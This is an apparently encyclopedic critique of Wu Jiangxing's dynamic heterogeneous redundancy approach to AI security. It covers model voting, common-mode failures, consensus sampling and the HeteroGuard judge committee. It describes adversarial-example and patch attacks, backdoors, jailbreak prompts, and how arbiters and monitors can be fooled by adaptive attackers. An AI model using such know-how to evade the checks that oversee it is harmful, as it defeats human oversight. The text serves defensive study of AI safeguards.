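# Criticisms and limits of Wu Jiangxing's endogenous security approach to AI

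## Wu's proposal for making AI systems secure through redundancy

Endogenous safety and security (ESS) is a theory of computer security developed by Wu Jiangxing, a Chinese network engineer and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The theory's central claim is that a system's own structure should protect it, because nobody can find and remove every hidden flaw. Wu directs the National Digital Switching System Engineering and Technological Research and Development Center in Zhengzhou and also works at Fudan University in Shanghai.

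Dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR) is the design that puts ESS into practice. Several different components do the same job in parallel, and the system compares their outputs and replaces any component that looks suspect. Engineers have built routers, firewalls and web servers this way. Wu now proposes it for AI, with several different models in place of different servers. How well it can work there depends mostly on how often different models make the same mistake at the same time.

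### The premise that hidden flaws will always remain

Wu (2022), in *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security*, argues that all hardware, software and algorithms do things besides their intended job. Wu calls these "dark functions". Some are accidental, such as programming errors and breakdowns. Others are deliberate, such as a backdoor (a hidden way into the system) that a manufacturer builds in without telling the user.

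Wu gives several reasons why nobody can eliminate every vulnerability and backdoor. The number of vulnerabilities grows with the amount and complexity of code. Modern products come out of long international supply chains, and no single country controls every link, which leaves many places to insert a backdoor. No existing method can check a complex program completely, so a system that looks safe today may turn out to be unsafe later. Wu also argues philosophically, quoting Hegel, that everything contains contradictions and every useful function therefore has drawbacks. The case depends mostly on the practical reasons, since a reader can reject the philosophical one and still accept that large systems go into service with undiscovered flaws.

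If so, finding and patching holes is limited, because it works only on known flaws and every protective tool a defender adds is itself software with dark functions of its own. Wu looks for an alternative in the vertebrate immune system, which disposes of most invaders without first having to identify them, and in aircraft engineering. In the 1970s, designers of flight controllers began to run several differently built units side by side and let them vote, so that an unknown design fault in one unit would not determine what the aircraft did.

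Voting among fixed units is vulnerable to attackers. Because the units stay the same, an attacker can learn about them by trial and error, and an attack that succeeds once will succeed again. DHR therefore resets, reconfigures or swaps its components over time, so that whatever the attacker has learned about them goes out of date. The hope is that even if nobody knows what the flaws are, an engineer can estimate the probability that several different components will produce the same wrong output.

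### What Wu and colleagues count as a flaw in deep learning

Wu and colleagues extended the theory to deep learning in 2024. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is the method behind nearly all current AI. The group classifies deep learning's security flaws by their origin.

Common problems occur in the software and hardware that run the model, and any computer system can have them. The group cites more than a hundred vulnerabilities reported since 2020 in TensorFlow, a widely used software framework for building models. It also cites a 2021 evaluation in which the Chinese security company 360 found more than 150 vulnerabilities across seven such frameworks. The group proposes to address these problems with the same method it already uses for cloud platforms, storage systems and routers.

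Individual problems belong to deep learning itself, and the group lists three "inabilities". People cannot trace in detail how a network gets from its training data to its answers, so engineers often cannot find the fault behind a wrong answer. A network also cannot detect when its own output is wrong or unfair, because its only standard is the data it learned from. The group's example is a Microsoft chatbot that took in a flood of abusive messages after its release and was swearing continuously within 16 hours. Third, networks find patterns in familiar data but reason poorly about the unfamiliar, and in the group's view they generate no new knowledge. By October 2026 Wu was warning audiences that AI-driven attacks were overtaking human experts, which is hard to reconcile with that last claim.

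The group concludes from the three inabilities that strengthening a single model will never be enough and that security has to come from a system of several models. But all three inabilities are properties of deep learning in general, so every network in such a system has them. Adding models therefore improves security only if these shared weaknesses lead different models to make different mistakes.

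### One input through a DHR system

A DHR system has three main parts, according to *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* (2026), a survey by researchers at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and a state electronics institute. A pool of parallel components, called executors, does the work. An arbiter compares the executors' outputs and decides what the system returns. A scheduler resets or replaces executors based on the arbiter's findings.

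Suppose a car reads traffic signs with three executors, models A, B and C. Their builders can make them different by varying the training data, the network's architecture or the training method. Someone then puts a few small stickers on a stop sign, creating an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong.

The system sends the same picture of the sign to all three models, which classify it independently. A and B answer "stop", but the stickers cause C to answer "speed limit". The arbiter compares the answers, returns the majority answer, "stop", to the car, and reports that C disagreed. The scheduler then replaces C with another model from the pool, so a different set of three classifies the next picture. Wu calls this kind of event a differential-mode failure. The models give different outputs, so comparing them can reveal that something is wrong.

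Now suppose the stickers mislead both B and C into answering "speed limit", so the car does not stop. This is a common-mode failure, in which enough executors give the same wrong output to win the vote. The possible outcomes for three models and a simple majority vote are as follows.

| Effect of the stickers | A | B | C | System returns | Executor under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model wrong | stop | stop | speed limit | stop | C |
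| Two wrong in different ways | stop | yield | speed limit | no majority | unclear |
| Two wrong in the same way | stop | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit | A |
| All three wrong in the same way | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit | none |

In the third row, the arbiter has marked A, the only model that read the sign correctly. This is worse than losing the vote, because a scheduler that relies on the arbiter will now remove A. Feedback repairs the system only as long as the majority is right. In the fourth row the models all agree, so nothing sets off the alarm.

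The system's output also depends on the arbiter's rule. Wu and colleagues have used both majority votes and averages of the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. Averaging can let one model overrule two. If A and B each give "stop" a probability of 0.6 and "speed limit" 0.4, while C gives them 0.02 and 0.98, the average favours "speed limit" by 0.59 to 0.41. Adversarial examples often cause confident errors like C's.

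The arbiter is also a problem for the theory. *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* lists a trustworthy arbiter and scheduler among the conditions for DHR to work, and warns of "catastrophic failure" if an attacker gets control of the arbiter. But by Wu's premise, the arbiter has dark functions like any other component. The survey proposes putting it in protected hardware or formally verifying it. That is plausible for a program that counts three votes, but much less so when the executors write paragraphs of text, because two correct answers may have hardly a word in common and judging whether they agree may itself require an AI model.

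### The relatively correct axiom

Wu's proposal relies on a principle he calls the relatively correct axiom to make common-mode failure rare. The principle is that everyone has shortcomings, but when many people do the same task independently, they seldom all make the same mistake. Despite its name, this is an empirical generalisation, and it depends on how independent the people really are. For example, three students who worked from the same faulty textbook will often agree on a wrong answer.

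Wu and colleagues recognize that neural networks are not obviously independent. An adversarial example made for one model often misleads others, a property called transferability. They attribute this to networks with different structures still drawing similar boundaries between categories. They argue that the axiom can be applied anyway because the models go wrong in different directions. Many attacks follow a model's gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would shift the output. According to the group, gradient directions vary almost randomly from model to model, so the same stickers may make model B classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign and model C classify it as a yield sign. An attacker can then cause errors in several models but will struggle to cause one particular error in all of them.

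If that is right, transferability mostly produces the second row of the table, where the system at least detects a problem. The argument works best for tasks with many possible answers. When there are only two, such as whether or not there is a pedestrian ahead, any two models that are wrong give the same wrong answer. The group also concedes that models with different structures still learn in similar ways and that one adversarial example can defeat several of them. It leaves the question of how to build models that differ enough to further research.

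Wu's second reason for expecting common-mode failure to be rare comes from network security. Wu argues that an attacker would have to cause the same wrong output in several different executors at once, while the system keeps changing them. Wu accepts that DHR cannot completely prevent this but considers it extremely unlikely. The reasoning is attractive for servers, since breaking into each one takes time. It applies poorly to the traffic sign, because the system itself sends the altered picture to every executor at once. The attacker does not have to coordinate the timing and needs only a picture that works on two of the three.

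### Wu's current position

In 2024 Wu's group still described the use of DHR for AI as a preliminary result and left open whether it would help with large language models. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) write more confidently in *AI for Engineering* that a DHR framework can turn poisoned training data, planted backdoors and flaws too deep to trace into problems that the system can mask and correct. The article is mainly about the future of networks and reports no new tests on AI models to support the claim.

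The paper does say more about cost. It says that variety helps a system cope with an unpredictable environment, but that a high degree of variety inevitably makes the system more complex to design and more expensive to build and maintain. To address this, it proposes using generative AI to produce the varied executors. This could well make them cheaper, but it could also make them more alike if a single AI model writes them all.

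Some supporters of ESS cite much lower overhead. In a trial on a 5G core network, according to *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security*, the security mechanism used less than 3% of processor and memory capacity. That figure excludes the work of managing the different components, and it is weak evidence about AI, because three models of equal size need about three times as much computation as one to classify each picture.

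*Generative AI Is Evolving Faster: How to Guard Against the New Challenges* (Ma, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, covers a talk Wu gave in Chengdu in January 2026. Wu said that better data, training and model structure could never remove the uncertainty about where an AI system stops being safe. Wu also said that most current AI problems are internal failures with no attacker behind them, so exercises that pit attackers against defenders do little to expose them. Wu argued that safety should come from how a system is built, with credible testing standards like those of the car industry. Much of the case for DHR, however, rests on how hard it is for an attacker to coordinate several break-ins, and that difficulty offers no protection when there is no attacker. Whether the executors fail together then depends entirely on how alike they are.

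At the TechWorld security conference in Beijing in October, Wu said that AI was transforming both the search for vulnerabilities and the planning of attacks, and that passive defence could not keep up, as Eastmoney reported in *Wu Jiangxing: AI-Driven Autonomous Attacks Are Surpassing the Limits of Human Experts* (2026). Wu called for a "science of construction" that would make digital systems secure by default, from design through to manufacture. The warning strengthens the case against relying on patches. But more capable attackers are also a problem for DHR, because they are better able to mount adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the whole defence and not just one model in it.

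### Four objections

No published criticism appears to address Wu's AI proposal by name, so the objections to it come from its supporters' concessions and from general research on machine learning.

- The models may fail together, a possibility that Wu concedes and that *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* treats as a challenge to DHR's core assumption.
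- Redundancy is costly, as Wu, Zou and colleagues accept.
- The security claims, which for differential-mode attacks go as far as complete suppression, outrun the tests, and Wu's group itself described its 2024 experiments on AI as limited validation.
- Voting may not help when every model has learned the same wrong goal, an objection that follows from general research on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training.

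## What voting among models can guarantee in theory

Voting can make a group of models far more reliable than any one of them, but only if the models rarely make the same mistake. Even a small rate of shared error removes most of the benefit.

### Three models, with and without a shared cause

Suppose three models each give a wrong answer on 5% of inputs and their errors are independent. Suppose also that all wrong models give the same answer, as they must when only two answers are possible. The majority is then wrong whenever at least two models are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.725%, about a seventh of one model's error rate. Five models would reduce it to 0.116%, and adding enough models would bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

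Now suppose the models share a flaw, such as a batch of mislabelled training pictures, that makes them all fail on the same 1.5% of inputs. On the rest, each model fails independently 3.5% of the time. A single model's error rate is 4.95%, about the same as before. But a vote of three is wrong 1.85% of the time and a vote of five 1.54%, and adding more models can't bring the rate below 1.5%. Testing the models one at a time would show almost no difference between the two cases, even though a vote of five fails thirteen times as often in the second.

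Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar floor for large groups of AI agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. In their mathematical model, the average loss in the worst cases stays above a fixed level no matter how many agents there are. Their numbers are only illustrative, so the result shows that a floor exists but not how high it is. They propose limiting how many agents depend on the same foundation model.

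### Why separately written programs fail together

Programs can fail together even if they have no parts in common and their authors have never met. Eckhardt and Lee showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They gave each input a difficulty, which is the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on it. If two teams work separately, the probability that both programs fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

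probability that both fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only when every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because even programs developed separately tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

For example, suppose models fail 2% of the time on 95% of inputs and 62% of the time on the other 5%. The mean failure rate is still 5%, so if failures were independent, two models would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. They actually fail together on 1.96%, nearly eight times as many. A vote of three models is wrong 3.5% of the time. Adding models raises that rate, because most models are wrong on the hard inputs and a larger vote is more likely to match the majority.

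| Number of models | Vote wrong: independent errors | Vote wrong: shared cause on 1.5% of inputs | Vote wrong: 5% of inputs hard for most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.95% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.725% | 1.85% | 3.50% |
| 5 | 0.116% | 1.54% | 3.59% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 1.5% | close to 5% |

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

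Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. This was far more than chance would produce if the programs failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They later found, in an analysis with Susan Brilliant, that some of the joint failures came from quite different programming mistakes that happened to affect the same inputs.

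The experiment shows that separate development is poor evidence of independent failure, so anyone who relies on independence has to measure it. Its results cannot be used to estimate how often neural networks fail together.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller replied to this pessimism in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that all teams find the same inputs hard. If two teams use deliberately different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the formula becomes:

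probability that both fail = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. If methods A and B in the example above each have trouble with a different 5% of inputs, the joint failure rate falls from 1.96% to 0.16%, below the 0.25% that independence predicts.

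This is the best theoretical support for Wu's emphasis on heterogeneity. Wu (2022), in *Problems and solutions regarding generalized functional safety in cyberspace*, goes further and argues that enough heterogeneity, though costly, makes a common-mode failure theoretically impossible. But Littlewood and Miller's result depends on which inputs each method tends to fail on, and two models with very different architectures can still tend to fail on the same pictures. A designer therefore has to compare the models' errors rather than count the differences in how they were built.

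### What "100%" suppression means

Jia and Li (2024), who support DHR, report in *Security & Safety Issues and Endogenous Security for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* that DHR suppressed 100% of differential-mode failures in a large number of white-box injection tests. In these tests, people who know a system's internals plant faults in it.

Most of this result follows from the definition, because only failures that comparison can reveal count as differential-mode. Wu likewise says that the arbiter masks or corrects any differential-mode output, whatever its cause. A correctly built arbiter will therefore catch every such failure. The tests are still useful, because a badly built arbiter could miss some, and a score of 100% is good evidence that the engineers built this one properly.

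The 100% score covers only differential-mode failures. It does not measure what share of faults in practice are differential-mode, and Jia and Li's abstract gives no figure for common-mode failures. In the example with the shared cause, a system could suppress every differential-mode failure and still return a wrong answer 1.85% of the time.

"Suppression" can also mean less than producing a correct answer. Cars have little spare computing power, and *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* describes an adaptation of DHR for them that uses two redundant models. Comparing two models can reveal a disagreement, but a majority vote can't settle it, so the system has to withhold its answer or use some other rule.

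Wu acknowledges common-mode failures, calling a wrong result "inevitable" once most executors agree on the same error. Wu also concedes that DHR has no theoretical benefit against some flaws in application software that can be exploited whichever executor is running, and recommends finding and blocking those by other means. An adversarial example that transfers between models resembles such a flaw, although Wu does not make the comparison.

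### The existence theorem and its assumptions

Wu also claims mathematical support for DHR by analogy with the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon proved that adding suitable redundancy to a message can make errors over a noisy channel as rare as desired, as long as the transmission rate stays below the channel's capacity. Wu treats executors as channels, and breakdowns and attacks as noise.

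According to Wu's first existence theorem, using enough executors can make the probability of a wrong output arbitrarily small if noise arrives randomly and the channels are memoryless, meaning that an executor's history does not affect its chance of failing now. The second theorem covers channels with memory, on the grounds that DHR keeps erasing the memory by resetting and replacing executors. It still assumes that noise arrives randomly.

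The theorem assumes that the models' errors have no shared cause, which is why it seems to contradict the table, where a shared cause keeps the error rate at 1.5% or more with any number of models. Shannon's result for memoryless channels treats the noise on each use of a channel as independent, so the chance that all the uses go wrong together shrinks as their number grows. A flaw common to all the executors affects them all at once, so adding more executors with that flaw does not make a shared failure less likely.

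Wu accepts that real attacks are not random, but he argues that DHR changes the system so unpredictably that attacks have the same effect as random noise, and he cites a proof in his 2020 book. This is reasonable for a server, where a reset can remove an intruder and a change of operating system can make the intruder's tools useless. But resetting a neural network reloads the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the same weaknesses, so a sticker that fooled the model before the reset will still fool it afterwards.

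Attackers also choose their inputs. In the example with hard inputs, a vote of three models is wrong on 3.5% of all inputs but on 68% of the hard ones. An attacker who can tell which inputs are hard will send only those, so the average error rate over random inputs is a poor measure of the system's safety.

Wu's own supporters consider the mathematics unfinished. *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* describes the evidence for DHR as mainly experimental and probabilistic. It lists as an open problem proving how much security DHR adds in the worst case, against attackers with unlimited resources or partial knowledge of how the system schedules its executors.

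### Criticism of mimic defence

Wu's design was known as mimic defence (拟态防御) before he applied it to AI, and the clearest criticism under that name comes from researchers who want to improve it. Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *An Input-Aware Mimic Defense Theory and its Practice*, say that existing versions have "great shortcomings". It is hard to say what counts as the same vulnerability in two completely different executors. Designers treat heterogeneity as fixed, although new vulnerabilities keep appearing. Schedulers check whether executors running at the same time share flaws, but not whether the next set has the same flaws, so a weakness can persist even when the system constantly changes its executors.

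To solve this, the group defines a vulnerability by the inputs that trigger it. The similarity of two executors is then the probability that both are wrong on a random input, which is the joint failure rate that Eckhardt and Lee calculated. Nobody can test every input, so the group estimates this probability from known inputs, assuming that these are an independent random sample of all inputs. In the group's simulations, an attack was about one-twelfth as likely to succeed against a scheduler that used these estimates as against the best existing method. The sampling assumption is the method's weak point because attackers look for inputs that a random sample is likely to miss.

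The third shortcoming bears directly on Wu's defence of DHR against common-mode failures. Wu argues that even if an attack causes such a failure, it may succeed only once. According to the later paper, as long as one executor's output still differs, the arbiter detects the difference and the system keeps changing its executors, so the attacker cannot keep the gain.

A system might draw three models at random from a pool of six for each picture. If a doctored picture makes two of the six give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote in 4 of the 20 draws, or 20% of the time. It would win every time with three fixed models that included both vulnerable ones, so changing the models helps. But if flagged models return to the pool after a reset, an attacker who can show the picture ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If the picture makes all six models give the same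 wrong answer, that answer wins every draw without raising an alarm.

Another criticism is that everything depends on a single part, the arbiter. Supporters of DHR have replied with new designs. In *Multimode Decision and Collaborative Scheduling Method for the Software Defined System on Wafer*, Li, Shen and Guo (2025) use several different arbiters on separate small chips and switch between them. They report that the system withstands differential-mode attacks on any one arbiter, with 5% to 47% more delay. In *Design and Implementation of Microcontroller Based on Dynamic Heterogeneous Redundancy Architecture*, Ouyang, Song and Lan instead build a single arbiter that combines hardware and software, and they make its own security a design goal.

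Both replies make sense for chips, where the arbiter's task is simple. Using several arbiters repeats the original problem one level up, since they may also share a flaw and something has to act on their combined decision. Engineers can accept this if the last part in the chain is small enough to check completely.

### Outputs that an arbiter cannot easily compare

All the calculations so far assume that the arbiter can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for labels but not for text, images or plans. *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* gives AI outputs as an example where simple rules cause many false alarms and more sophisticated ones are too slow and expensive.

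The survey describes an alternative in which the arbiter monitors each executor's behavior, including its memory use, timing and operating system calls. This could expose a hacked server that opens a hidden network connection. It is less promising for detecting a neural network's errors, because the network performs much the same calculations whether its answer is right or wrong.

Voting step by step can also combine safe plans into a dangerous one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, a survey of attacks on robots and other AI systems that predict the results of their actions, point out that a series of steps can be dangerous even if each step is safe. Suppose three AI agents each plan to replace a company's database. One copies the old database to a second disk before deleting it, another exports it to a file, and the third takes a snapshot of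 the whole server. All three plans are safe, but each precaution appears in only one of them, so a step-by-step vote rejects every precaution by two to one and approves the deletion. If the arbiter compares whole plans instead, it finds three different answers and no majority, although every agent was right.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a way to combine models without comparing their answers. The method uses the probability that a language model assigns to every possible text, including texts written by other models.

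The system picks one of its models at random to write an answer, then calculates how probable that exact answer is under each model. It divides the average of the *s* lowest probabilities, where the designer chooses *s*, by the average of all of them. The result is the probability that the system returns the answer. If it does not return the answer, it starts again with a new one, and after *R* unsuccessful rounds it declines to answer. The system therefore almost never returns a text that is probable under one model but very improbable under the others.

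In each round, the probability that the system returns a particular answer equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This average is no higher than the average for any *s* models, including the *s* safest. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which models are safest and the models' errors are not independent.

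Consensus sampling can protect against some errors that defeat a majority vote. Suppose model A gives "stop" a probability of 98% and "speed limit" 2%, while the stickers have caused B and C to give the reverse probabilities. A majority vote on their top answers returns "speed limit". Consensus sampling with *s* = 1 and five rounds returns "speed limit" about 9% of the time, "stop" about 9% of the time, and no answer the other 82%. A car could slow down when it gets no answer.

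This protection depends on the designer's choice of *s*. With *s* = 2, the average would include B or C, and "speed limit" would get through far more often. A lower *s* needs fewer safe models but produces more refusals. Refusals also become more common when safe models word their answers differently. If model A writes 100 words and B gives each word nine-tenths of the probability that A does, B's probability for the whole text is about 38,000 times lower, and the system will probably reject a good answer.

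Kalai, Kalai and Zamir acknowledge that their method requires safe models to overlap in what they would write, and that the risk can add up over repeated use. They also state that the method offers no protection if all the models are unsafe. If every model has learned the same wrong goal and assigns a high probability to the same harmful action, the system will return that action just as a majority vote would.

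## Tests of the approach by its own researchers

Researchers who support Wu's approach have shown that several differently trained models together are harder to fool than one when the attacker works from only one of them. They have much less evidence about attacks on the whole system. Their main image experiments, from 2024, used small networks. In 2026 a team at Fudan University applied the idea to language models, with mixed results.

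### Attacking one model of three

*Harnessing dynamic heterogeneous redundancy to empower deep learning safety and security* (Zhang, Chen and Huang, 2024) describes experiments in which Wu's group extended DHR to deep learning. In one, the group trained three ResNet18 models, which are small image-recognition networks, to sort pictures into 100 categories. All three had the same architecture, so the group used a training method that increases the differences between their weights. The group then altered pictures to fool one of the models, showed them to all three and combined the outputs.

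Two of the attacks, PGD and BIM, follow the chosen model's gradient in small steps. The third, SPSA, estimates the gradient from how small changes to the input affect the output. Each attack could change any pixel only up to a set limit. The limits of 0.003 and 0.005, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, are each about one of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital picture. The group compared its method with ADP and DEG, two earlier ways of training models to differ from one another.

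| Attack on one model | Limit | Accuracy of one model | Three models, ADP | Three models, DEG | Three models, the group's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.66% | 84.68% | 84.36% | 83.98% |
| PGD | 0.003 | 8.54% | 46.12% | 62.58% | 64.16% |
| PGD | 0.005 | 11.23% | 29.74% | 46.04% | 56.44% |
| BIM | 0.003 | 4.38% | 40.12% | 58.48% | 61.62% |
| BIM | 0.005 | 2.21% | 26.40% | 39.26% | 51.32% |
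| SPSA | 0.003 | 66.84% | 78.42% | 78.32% | 78.84% |
| SPSA | 0.005 | 53.88% | 68.36% | 75.50% | 75.84% |

The improvement over a single model is large, but the comparison does not include three models trained without any special method. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from making the models differ and how much came from adding two models that nobody had attacked.

The stronger PGD attack also cut the accuracy of the group's whole system from 84% to 56%, even though it was aimed at only one of the system's three models. Either the altered pictures misled the other models too, or the attacked model was so confident in its errors that it outweighed the other two.

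The attacks seem to have been weaker than they could have been. The group ran PGD for only ten steps, and the single model did better against it with the larger limit (11.23%) than with the smaller one (8.54%). A larger limit still allows all the smaller changes, so a well-tuned attack should never do worse with it.

In another experiment, the group trained eleven ResNet18 models on differently processed versions of the same pictures, such as outlines or texture measurements. The task was easier, with only five categories. Attacking one model cut its accuracy from at least 95% to between 3% and 21%. The effect on the others depended heavily on which model the group attacked. In the best cases, ten of the eleven models kept at least 80% accuracy, but in the worst cases only four did. This supports the point from Littlewood and Miller's theory that designers have to measure whether models fail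 together.

### Attacking all the models at once

An attacker who knows the whole system can calculate a gradient for the combined output and use it to look for a change that misleads the group. Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind with five attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Their test is much closer to an adaptive attack than the one in the table.

Here they used a different training method, EADSR, which controls what data each of the three models learns from. EADSR lost accuracy under attack, but they report that it did notably better than ADP and one other earlier method against multi-step attacks. Neither of the group's own training methods went through both tests. The 56% in the table was therefore measured on a system that the group never attacked as a whole, and that system's accuracy against an attacker who knew all three models could be far lower.

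The history of ADP is a reason to expect that. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed it, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, so that models would agree on the right answer but rank the wrong answers differently. Wu's relatively correct axiom rests on a similar hope, that models which make mistakes will make different ones. Independent researchers later adapted stronger attacks to ADP and removed most or all of the protection it had seemed to give. Wu's group used ADP as a baseline after this, so outperforming it is not a demanding test.

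None of these tests included the random replacement of models that DHR calls for. Replacement can make attacks harder, but it can also make a weak system look strong in a standard test. One ensemble that chose its models at random kept about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a common set of small images, under the standard AutoAttack test, but only about 18% under an adaptive attack.

### The patch test and the competition

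Zhang and colleagues also tested a printed patch meant to hide a person from object detectors. They designed the patch to fool one of three detectors and had a person hold it. That detector and one other missed the person, and only the third succeeded. The group presents this as an example of the ensemble's effectiveness.

With a simple majority vote, the system would have missed the person, and the arbiter would have flagged the one correct detector as suspect. The paper does not state how the system combined the three outputs in this test. A rule that accepts any single detection would have found the person, but it would also pass on every false alarm from all three detectors. That may be sensible for a car that needs to detect pedestrians, but it gives up the protection that voting offers against a single faulty detector. Averaging could have found or missed the person, depending on how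 confident each detector was.

The group also entered an ensemble of detectors in the sixth "QiangWang" Mimic Defense International Elite Challenge, a hacking competition it organized itself. The group reports that the system effectively resisted adversarial and backdoor attacks, but does not say how many contestants attacked it or how many attempts they made.

The organizers showed contestants only one of the models in the ensemble. Like the table above, the competition therefore mainly tested whether an attack on a known model carries over to unknown ones. Secrecy hinders attackers, but it can fail, because models leak and attackers can learn about a hidden model by sending it inputs. The competition does not show what happens once an attacker knows the other models.

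### Parts of DHR that the 2024 experiments left out

Some of the 2024 experiments did not test a DHR system. In one defence against backdoors, the group made three cleaned-up versions of a compromised language model and used them to train a single new model. That model may be safer, but it has no executors to compare and no arbiter. In another defence, the group combined several models but first retrained each to ignore triggers, the hidden signals that activate a backdoor, so the good result reflects the retraining as well as the redundancy.

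The group acknowledges much of this in the conclusion, where it calls its evidence "limited validation", says that testing diversity is only one step, and leaves for later research how to measure the differences between models and arbitrate between them. The conclusion reflects the experiments better than the abstract, where the group claims that systems based on DHR are more effective than existing defences.

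### A committee of judges for language models

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of comparing free-form answers by having the executors classify answers instead of writing them. One language model answers the user. Three smaller models, called judges, then read the question and the answer, and each outputs 1 for harmful or 0 for safe. The system flags the answer if at least two judges output 1.

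The Fudan team took 5,000 prompts from ten public sources. About 30% were benign and 30% malicious, and the rest were complex or borderline cases, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Five target models answered the prompts. The team tested all 20 possible trios of six judge models, each from a different model family. For comparison, it had three copies of one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, vote on the same answers. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, provided the reference labels for whether each answer was harmful.

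In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that were harmful, recall is the share of harmful answers that the judges flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that they flagged. The figures for mixed trios are medians over all 20.

| Target model | Precision: mixed | Precision: copies | Recall: mixed | Recall: copies | False positives: mixed | False positives: copies |
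|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 52.5% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7% | 23.6% | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 8.6% | 8.9% | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1% | 32.8% | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 34.0% | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

The mixed trios never beat the copies on both precision and recall for the same target. Their precision was higher on the two GLM models and lower on the other three. On the GLM models, they flagged fewer safe answers but missed more harmful ones. On the Qwen models, they caught more harmful answers but flagged more than twice as many safe ones.

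Chen and colleagues argue that the GLM-4-9B-Chat result does not come only from flagging less, because precision rose and false positives fell together. But both changes usually occur when a committee flags less, and recall usually drops too, as it did here, from 49.6% to 43.6%. Chen and colleagues also write that mixed committees improved the trade-off between precision and false positives on most targets, though their results show both measures improving on only two of the five.

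A typical trio missed almost a third of harmful answers even on Qwen3.5-9B, where recall was highest. On phi-4, only about 1% of answers were harmful, or roughly 50 out of 5,000. A typical trio would catch about 11 of those and flag more than ten times as many safe answers.

Variety among the judges did help in some cases. When phi-4 wrote a story in which girls humiliate a sexist boy, all three Llama copies rated it safe. In a mixed trio, the Llama judge made the same mistake, but judges from the Qwen and Gemma families outvoted it. The more judges flagged an answer, the more likely it was to be harmful, and this likelihood rose most sharply between one vote and two.

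The team also reports that answers flagged by one trio were up to 16 times as likely to be harmful as the average answer, and gives GLM-4-9B-Chat as the example. The ratio cannot be that high for this model, because about 7.8% of its answers were harmful. Even if every flagged answer had been harmful, the ratio would have been about 13.

### How much the HeteroGuard comparison can show

The comparison is a weak test of whether variety helps. The team repeated only one of its six judges, Llama-3.1-8B, so the result depends on how good a judge that model is. A better test would compare each mixed trio with three copies of each of its members.

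Another problem is that the reference labels come from a Qwen model, while two of the five targets and one of the six judges are also Qwen models, and that judge is in half of the trios. If Qwen models tend to make the same mistakes, the Qwen judge will be scored as correct when it makes the same mistake as the reference model. The team excluded judges from the DeepSeek family to reduce their overlap with the Qwen targets, but kept the Qwen judge.

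Chen and colleagues checked the labels by having another advanced model label 100 of the answers, although they titled the chart of the results "Human validation". The two models' labels matched on 99. Only eight or nine of the 100 were harmful, too few to show how reliable the labels are on harmful answers.

Even that number is in doubt, because the team reports a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.795, while the counts in its chart give 0.94. With 99 agreements out of 100, a kappa of 0.795 would mean that only two or three answers in the sample were harmful.

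The team used fixed committees and says it does not claim to have built a full DHR system, which would also replace judges while running. It also did not try to fool the judges. Some prompts were attacks on the model that answered, but nobody wrote them as an adaptive attacker would, to produce harmful answers that the judges would rate as safe.

The team concludes that HeteroGuard is a triage tool, not a complete safety guardrail. An operator could log answers with one vote against them, send those with two to a stronger reviewer, and block those with three. This use is reasonable as long as nobody treats an unflagged answer as safe.

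### What redundancy costs

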